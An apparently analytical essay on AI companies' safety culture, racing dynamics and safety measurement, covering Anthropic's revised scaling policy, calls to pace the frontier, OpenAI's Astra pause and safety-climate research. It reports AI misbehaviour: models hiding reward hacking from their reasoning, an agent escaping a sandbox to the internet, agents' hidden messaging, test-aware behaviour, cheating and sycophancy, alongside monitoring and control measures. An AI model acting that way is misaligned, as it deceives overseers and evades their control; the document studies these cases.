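In February 2026 Anthropic acted on similar reasoning. In its earlier safety frameworks, it had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise with a list of measures it would take regardless of its rivals and a list of stricter measures it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet occurred. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive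 who saw no sense in unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement. It had hoped that seeing a model cross a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time it finished. Governments had been slow to act on safety. One company might also be unable to build some of the highest safeguards alone, such as security that can keep out the most capable state hackers.

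An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company will respond to its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay a very powerful model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own model until it meets their standard. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to copy it, but won't necessarily delay a model. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July and kept the appendix.

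The appendix contains no promise to delay if a reckless competitor is close behind, which is when Armstrong and colleagues would expect the most danger. Anthropic also asks for "strong evidence" about all its serious competitors, so one secretive company could be enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. In the invented game, requiring that much certainty makes sense for a company with a v of about 0.5. A company that cared nearly as much about a rival's safe success as about its own could reasonably be careful on much weaker evidence.

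In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they first reacted badly to the loss of the pause promise but came to view the change more favourably. The old promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of ability without equivalent ones. The new policy starts from a lower standard, which Anthropic may raise, and keeps the safeguards already in place. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause.

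Williams and Freund thought an honest limit was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep, but they saw two drawbacks. A pause by a leading developer would have been a credible warning, and a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends its launch won't have the same effect. Other companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. There may be another drawback inside Anthropic, because a tester who wants to stop a launch can no longer appeal to a rule that applies regardless of what competitors do.

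### Employees organise across companies

In July 2026, employees of rival companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

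The signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, which probably made it easier for senior managers to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the letter helped create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge is useful in itself in a stag hunt, where two companies may both prefer to be careful but still race because neither knows what the other prefers.

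Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September brought private worries into public debate. "Jacob took the group chat public," one colleague wrote, according to The Irish Times. Workers at several companies met in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged workers who stayed in their jobs to consider how they could use their leverage.

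Employees have a good deal of leverage, because top researchers are scarce and companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including an auditing bill in California. OpenAI said its policy positions came from what it was seeing in its own technology. Its dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn suggests that employees' influence has limits, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

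### The calls to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that progress had accelerated sharply since the summer as AI took on more of the work of building its successors. The other was the Hugging Face breach, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

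Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In terms of the game, embedded evaluators create the trust by giving each company better grounds to believe that its rivals are being careful.

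Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman had told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside rivals, and he promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new abilities back from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei described, since the Hugging Face breach happened during a test.

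Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* expresses doubt that voluntary restraint would last. Biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference in California managed to keep research on new DNA techniques from outpacing what they knew about the risks, but they were scientific rivals, and companies racing for profit rarely hold back.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei (2026), proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the pace of progress and the use of new models to build their successors. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January, to improve its security and alignment. OpenAI called for guardrails the same day, according to *Anthropic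 CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

No particular incident prompted the delay, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

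The delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay, from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has postponed one training run, while the rest of its research continues. METR had recently estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping.

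Waiting before using a new model for AI research is a less publicised measure than delaying a training run, but it could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about 4 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Such a wait directly slows the use of AI to speed up AI research, which delaying a training run does not. These figures come from one group's model of a future nobody has observed, so the ranking of the measures is more useful than the exact delays.

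Outsiders can't easily check either measure. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company will decide when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, as a risk to investors. The post accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But that is weak evidence for a rival deciding whether to slow down too. An embedded evaluator who could see the training schedule and report on it would be a much better source of evidence.

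The announcement doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, although some funds had to buy them because the company was joining a stock index. This is weak evidence against the belief that investors always punish caution, and six weeks is only a mild test of that belief.

### Antitrust law and foreign rivals

The companies fear that an agreement among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law, which exists to stop firms from colluding at their customers' expense. The fear is reasonable, because an agreement to release better models later resembles an agreement to restrict supply, and a judge may not believe that the motive was safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

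Some kinds of coordination are harder than others. Publishing a safety technique requires no agreement, and a shared method of testing leaves companies free to compete on everything else. Agreeing to limit the pace of progress is harder, but a law imposing limits on every company would remove the need for an agreement. Government backing may also make private cooperation work better. Askell and colleagues compared two industry schemes in the United States, one for nuclear plants and one for chemical companies. They suggested that the nuclear scheme was more successful because a government regulator could monitor it and impose real penalties.

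An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who have already produced competitive models. In Armstrong and colleagues' equation, with μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but adding a third raises the chance of disaster to about 33%. President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Each side could reasonably suspect the other of wanting a slowdown only on terms that favour itself.

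Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far the United States could slow down without China. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months and considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and therefore probably an international deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but by his own figures the lead would allow a year at most, so the rest would depend on China slowing down too. In his November essay, he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could be a modest start.

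Competition with China is a weaker argument against small delays than against long ones. If six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous abilities by 2 or 3 days, it probably also shortens the lead over China by only a few days.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for instance by obtaining rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Judging from long experience of companies, he thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the two sides really disagreed about the technology.

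A rule can be well meant and still protect the company that proposed it. For example, a slowdown that froze companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. But a company stuck in a prisoner's dilemma has an honest reason to ask for regulation, since a law would bind its rivals too. Looking at which companies a proposed rule burdens would help distinguish the two cases. Embedded evaluators, waiting periods and limits on frontier training fall mainly on the largest developers, including Anthropic, whose framework also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A rule that required an expensive licence for every model, however weak, would fit Sacks's accusation much better.

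### Whether one company's example moves the others

Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its good practices in order to compete with it, which Amodei calls a race to the top. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, and that its racing encourages others to race as well. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think that spreading them justifies encouraging the race.

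Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in a letter to his old colleagues that rival companies needed communication, trust and shared standards. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* quotes his view that when a company has alienated those it wants to influence, "it is difficult to lead them by example". He thought Amodei had been dismissive about a major safety disclosure by OpenAI. Since leaving, he had come to see his own earlier attitude to Altman as "far too cynical". He still credited Anthropic with attracting altruistic people and doing valuable safety research.

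Zarkesh's argument is weaker for practices that help a company compete. If OpenAI loses recruits because Anthropic has better safeguards, it has a reason to copy the safeguards even if it dislikes Anthropic. A slowdown is different, because the company that slows down first has to believe that its rival won't use the chance to get ahead. Hostility also lowers v, since people who despise a competitor won't value its success much.

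In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. To keep this promise, OpenAI's leaders would have to decide that a rival fit the description, and the rival would have to accept their help.

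## How culture and technical safety work affect each other

To keep its 2018 promise, OpenAI would have to judge how close a rival was to AGI and how safe the rival's project was. Such judgements need technical tools, which sometimes arrive too late. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a set of LessWrong posts, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what it writes in its chain-of-thought. A model with that skill could keep a bad intention out of the reasoning that researchers read. Nobody knew the model had this skill when it came out, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist, so even a very careful company could not have acted on it.

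Technical safety work produces measurements and early warnings that a company's staff can act on. It also lets the company set thresholds, which are test results that trigger an agreed response. Safety culture affects which tools researchers get the time and chips to build, how carefully staff use them, and what happens after a bad result. For example, a company that never funds a test for deception won't get the warnings that test could have provided.

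Technical work also affects how much computing power safety measures need. Under the wider monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Ruthenis's hypothetical surcharge was half that, though it applied to whole training runs. If researchers cut the 20% to 2%, managers would have much less reason to switch the monitors off on a busy day. But someone has to fund that research first, and a company that resents the extra computing may prefer to monitor less.

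### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026 Google disclosed a mistake in how it had trained a model. Developers often penalise a model for the shortcuts known as reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that in one training run, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

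Cheng quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track real shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought the model was improving a lot when it was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

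OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" teaches it to hide its intent, and had recommended against strong pressure of this kind. Google's own policy is to avoid such pressure. This was therefore a failure of execution, because Google had a sensible rule and unintentionally broke it in a training run. Under the just-culture test, it looks like human error. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the incident is weak evidence about Google's culture.

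Anthropic's record on the same problem is more worrying because the mistake recurred. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how the company exposed its models' reasoning to the program that scores them. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided whether it wanted to prevent this. With Opus 4.6, a technical error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, and Anthropic noticed and reported it. A separate error, discovered later, affected about 8% of training episodes for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and had gone unnoticed for a long time.

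Redwood Research argues that a check would have taken little work. Somebody could have read 100 random examples of what the scoring program received. With 8% of examples faulty, the chance of seeing at least one faulty example would have been 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. For the earlier error, the chance would have been about 1%, so catching it required an automatic test, such as altering only the reasoning and seeing whether the score changed. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would take one person a couple of weeks. It guesses that the cause was organisational, with many teams building training tasks in parallel and nobody responsible for checking them all.

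That is only an outsider's guess, and Redwood adds that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its case that the models were safe, so the company may take more care over the things it does rely on. But the history shows how culture affects technical work. An engineer could fix the first error, but asking where else the same thing might be happening, which Westrum called inquiry, required someone with the time and authority to look at other teams' work.

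Google deserves modest credit for disclosing an embarrassing accident in a 217-page report, which gave rival companies evidence they can use. By contrast, in April 2025 it had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an expert quoted by Kahn and Nolan in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* called the report "meager". Still, a company gives up little by admitting a mistake in a small run that supports its existing policy. Details of how long the error lasted, who found it and what now prevents it would be better evidence of the company's habits than the admission.

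### A measurement that stopped work

The highest level of danger in OpenAI's safety framework is called Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in the framework to pause development at that point while it worked out further safeguards. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it would delay the release.

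OpenAI confirmed in an account published on 18 August that it had stopped a good deal of work. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tried smaller ones and looked for stronger evidence that the models were aligned. Many other jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI planned to move safety and alignment research first. That priority is better evidence of a safety culture than a statement of values, given how the company had handled the Superalignment team's requests for chips.

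OpenAI gave both the cyber finding and the Hugging Face break-in as causes of the pause, but it has described their relative importance in different ways. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, a spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) said of Astra's delay that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI had then taken extra time to make the launch safe. The cyber finding did have some effect, because OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools once it had the result. It is unknown whether a threshold alone would have stopped the work without the break-in. Fortune describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

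Even so, the threshold probably made the decision easier. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern matters less than whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. An engineer who wanted to delay Astra could point to a rule the company wrote before anyone knew which model would trigger it or how much money would be at stake.

The rule delayed Astra but didn't keep it off the market. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI always said it would release the model eventually, and the rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the finding. OpenAI shelved an Astra launch later that month, presumably of a newer version. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, the general version refuses requests such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. Without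 those safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had the ability that caused the pause, so the case for releasing it depended on how well the safeguards would hold.

A test also stops being useful as a warning once a model scores 100%. The next model can't score higher, however much more dangerous it is, so even a company whose staff would respect a threshold needs researchers to keep building harder tests.

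OpenAI built at least one new test from its own accident. According to *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, from the Russian news site The Insider, Sol exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases and Astra in none when the Hugging Face incident was reconstructed with the usual safeguards off. OpenAI's safety report for the release, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also has a section on unintended communication between agents, the behaviour behind the hidden message board. Safety culture and technical work should support each other in this way, with an investigation producing a test and the test informing the next release. Astra's result should be interpreted cautiously, because even if OpenAI ran the test 100 times, zero failures would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A model that avoids last summer's mistake may also make a different one.

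### Warnings that changed nothing

In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft beforehand against rushing the release without more training, because the chatbot might give inaccurate or bizarre answers. Within ten days of the launch, a *New York Times* columnist had published a long conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. In its account of the first week, Microsoft said that chats of 15 or more questions could provoke answers that did not match the tone it had designed. It then limited conversations to five questions.

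The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the harm was mostly embarrassment. Microsoft could argue that it learned about long conversations by releasing the product and fixed the problem within days. But OpenAI's warning had none of the advantages that the Astra finding later had. There was no agreed number of bizarre answers that would delay the launch, and the warning came from a supplier. Google had announced its own chatbot the day before the launch, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". OpenAI made a similar choice in 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users despite its testers' unease about the update.

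Changing a test to avoid a bad result is worse than ignoring the result, because an ignored result is still there for someone else to find. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would badly hurt the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run by its depositors. An AI company could do the same by dropping the most alarming questions from a test, or by redefining the "Critical" risk level shortly before a model reached it. Some revisions are justified, since early tests are often poor, but a revision deserves more trust if staff propose it before they know which models will pass.

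Test results are also becoming less clear-cut. Google wrote that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching several of the company's danger thresholds, including one for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. In such cases companies increasingly run a range of tests and then judge the overall picture, so the conclusion depends more on the people judging. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, writes that this works in a company with a strong safety culture and "utterly fails" where leaders want safety theatre. He thinks the three leading developers' decisions have been reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

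### Safety relative to capability

A company can do a lot of good safety research and still become more dangerous if its models' abilities grow faster than its control over them. For this reason, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has argued with several colleagues that safety research should aim to improve safety relative to general capability. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), he and Mantas Mazeika urged researchers to prefer work that makes models safer without making them much more capable.

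Suppose that a company's agents take a dangerous shortcut in 2% of tasks, and that researchers halve the rate. Customers are impressed and give the new agents four times as many tasks. The agents now take twice as many dangerous shortcuts as before, and if they can also do three times as much damage with each one, the expected harm is six times higher. The company's total risk has gone up even though the researchers succeeded in making shortcuts less frequent.

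Some apparent safety research may not do even that much. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues, tested dozens of language models on knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score for each model. It then compared the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking on capability. The rankings matched closely on many benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, so a company could raise its safety score simply by training a bigger model. But on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse.

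Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to mean passing off capability gains as safety progress. More broadly, it means presenting any work or policy as safety when it does little to reduce risk. This can happen without dishonesty. A team whose truthfulness score rises with every model may believe its methods are working, and its managers may decide the company can safely move faster.

Selective comparison can have the same effect. Mowshowitz complains that Google's report compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. He found this clearest in the sycophancy results. Choosing one earlier model before the tests and using it throughout would remove the suspicion of cherry-picking with almost no extra work.

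Recent results on cheating show how hard it can be to tell whether a model cheats less because it is more capable or because it was trained not to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measured how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and models from several other companies were above 10%. Since the leading companies did best, the benchmark may partly measure capability. But Anthropic's flagship, Fable 5.2, cheated about five times as often as Astra, which suggests that training aimed at the problem also makes a difference. Comparing many models of equal ability would give a clearer answer. Gray Swan warns that even a small rate adds up, because agents have so many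 chances to cheat in a day's work.

Hendrycks's criterion has a drawback if people apply it too strictly. A model that understands instructions better may do less harm because it is more capable, and patients who get fewer wrong answers about their medicines are safer whether the improvement is called safety or capability. Companies are also quickest to adopt safety methods that improve their products, as Ruthenis hoped they would. The criterion works best as a guide to spending. A company will pay for useful capability anyway, so a safety budget should go mainly to work that no product team would fund.

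### Safe components and unsafe systems

Most of these measurements describe a model, and a safe model may still be part of an unsafe system. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, illustrates this in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) with the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the spacecraft's legs jolted as they unfolded and their sensors briefly signalled touchdown. The software then switched off the engines, as its specification required, about 40 metres above the ground. The legs and the software both worked as designed, but their interaction caused the crash.

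Kroll and colleagues apply this to AI. Engineers can verify that each component meets its specification and still learn little about whether the whole system is safe, because safety is emergent, meaning it depends on how the components interact. They treat a model's alignment as one component requirement among others, such as those for the filters and monitors around it. Their definition of an AI system also includes the review process, staff incentives and the beliefs people hold at work, so on this view, improving a company's culture is part of the engineering.

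OpenAI's incidents give the argument some support. In one case, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, a monitor detected within minutes that an agent had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the internet. The automatic stop then failed, and the agent continued for more than two hours. This was partly an ordinary breakdown, but it shows that even an excellent alarm is of little use on its own. The June alarm before the Hugging Face attack fits Leveson's theory better, because the monitoring tool worked and the on-call staff diagnosed the problem correctly, but the test still continued.

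Kroll and colleagues also draw a conclusion that many AI safety researchers would dispute. They reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from hypothetical future inventions, especially when these questions distract from how harm arises in real systems. They think people who worry about extinction have settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignored decades of safety science. They write that unexpected behavior in a complex, poorly understood system is a familiar kind of surprise and doesn't prove that the system has new abilities.

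The usual reply is that a model pursuing its own aims is unlike a valve or a sensor. Redwood Research makes part of this case. It warns that AI systems might actively try to undermine safety work, and that a capable model could find and exploit the small fraction of activity a company forgot to monitor. A model may also behave better when it suspects a test, which a faulty sensor can't do. Mowshowitz reports that Argon is much more aware than earlier Google models that it may be under test. He quotes a passage in which Argon rejected a way of cheating because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It is welcome that Argon rejected the cheat, but the passage doesn't show what it would do if it didn't expect to appear in a paper.

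Leveson's theory can accommodate much of this. She treats safety as a control problem, in which whoever is in charge needs accurate feedback about the system's state. A model that hides its reasoning corrupts that feedback, as in Google's accident, and engineers could treat this as a hazard like any other. Kroll and colleagues could add that a model's aims have a source. For example, OpenAI's agents probably got their habit of probing other systems from the rewards in their training.

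Both sides seem to be right about the Hugging Face attack. A safety engineer would recognise most of its causes, but the model also found a new way out within two days of a repair, which no reactor component has ever done. Although accidents arise in systems, one part of a system may still become the main source of danger.

Safety science also depends heavily on learning from disasters. Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", and admit that people often enforce a precaution only after an accident. People who fear extinction from AI are worried about an accident that nobody would survive to learn from.

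## How safety culture is measured

A catastrophe would reveal a weak safety culture too late, so regulators, investors and staff need earlier signs. In older industries, researchers have mostly surveyed workers about safety climate and then checked whether workplaces with better answers had fewer injuries.

### Climate and injuries

These studies usually report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At −1, injuries fall in a perfectly straight line as the climate score rises, and at 0 the two have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in injuries associated with variation in climate.

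*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies from industries such as mining, health care and manufacturing. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that measured climate before counting injuries from those that counted injuries first.

| Researchers | What they compared | Sample | Correlation | Share of variation |
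|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Each worker's view of climate with that worker's accidents and injuries | 27,639 workers | −0.14 | 2% |
| Christian and colleagues | A group's shared view of climate with the group's accidents and injuries | 421 groups | −0.39 | 15% |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's climate with its later injuries | About 450 groups | −0.24 | 6% |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's injuries with its later climate | 251 groups | −0.29 | 8% |

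Even the strongest of these correlations, −0.39, leaves 85% of the variation unexplained. If both measures followed bell curves, about 63% of the groups with an above-average climate would have fewer injuries than average, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of that size is useful to an insurer covering thousands of workplaces, but it doesn't help much in predicting injuries at any one of them.

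The link between safety climate and injuries is weaker for individuals than for groups, partly because injuries are rare. A worker with a 1 in 50 chance of injury in a given year will probably be unhurt whether the climate is good or bad. A group of 100 such workers can expect two injuries, so differences between groups start to show. Averaging many people's answers also reduces the effect of individual moods and grudges. An AI company that surveyed its staff would therefore learn more by comparing teams than by comparing people.

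Climate was more closely related to behaviour. Christian and colleagues found that it had a correlation of about 0.5 with safe conduct, such as following procedures and helping colleagues work safely. Most of the individual-level studies relied on workers' reports of their own behaviour, so cheerful workers may have rated both their employer and themselves generously. But self-reporting doesn't seem to have inflated the injury results, because the group-level link between climate and injuries was stronger when the injury data came from medical or official records.

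Results also varied widely between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between a group's climate and its later injuries could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the workplace. Workers' views of management's commitment to safety were the most dependable part of the questionnaires, with a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries and a likely range that stayed below zero. The longer the period over which researchers counted later injuries, the weaker their correlation with the original climate score. At a company that doubles its staff in a year, a survey could be out of date within months.

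Many safety climate questionnaires included questions about other things, most often how risky the job was. This made the link between safety climate and injuries look stronger, because people in dangerous jobs get hurt more often whatever their managers do. Researchers surveying AI staff could easily make a similar mistake by asking whether AI might cause a catastrophe, since employees could say yes whether their company was careful or careless.

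### Cause, effect and missing reports

Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted later safety climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries. The difference is too small to mean much, but cause and effect may run both ways. Somebody who sees a colleague break an arm is likely to think less of the employer's safety programme. A shortage of money could also cause both injuries and a poor climate, by leaving equipment worn out and staff unhappy.

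Newer and larger surveys still have this problem. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* (Geczik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses two waves of survey answers from American firefighters and ambulance crews, with 22,719 people in the first. In that wave, each extra point out of 100 for supervisors' support for safety was associated with 5% lower odds of injury, so a ten-point difference would be associated with odds about 40% lower. However, the questionnaire asked about injuries over the previous 12 months, so the injuries came before the climate scores. The fire departments had also volunteered to take part, and those with the worst climates may have been less likely to volunteer.

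Unreported injuries are a separate difficulty. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that workers fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, some because they fear discipline and others because they would lose a bonus. If a careful plant reports 9 of its 10 injuries and a careless plant reports 8 of its 20, the careless plant looks safer. Such errors would make safety climate seem less important than it is, because the most injuries go unreported where the climate is worst. AI companies' incident counts are hard to compare for the same reason.

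Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying nuclear plants, because regulators and industry bodies record many things about the plants that staff can't easily hide. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) collected 2,876 survey responses from 63 American sites, covering 97% of the country's nuclear plants. They compared each site's average score with 11 performance indicators, both at the time and a year later. The indicators included unplanned emergency shutdowns, inspectors' findings, human errors and complaints to the regulator.

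Morrow and colleagues found statistically significant links between the survey scores and several of the indicators. They had expected correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 in size, which would account for 4 to 9% of the variation. With only 63 sites, a correlation had to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed weaker real links. It could also have found a false one, since 11 indicators at two points in time make 22 tests, and about one of those would look significant by chance.

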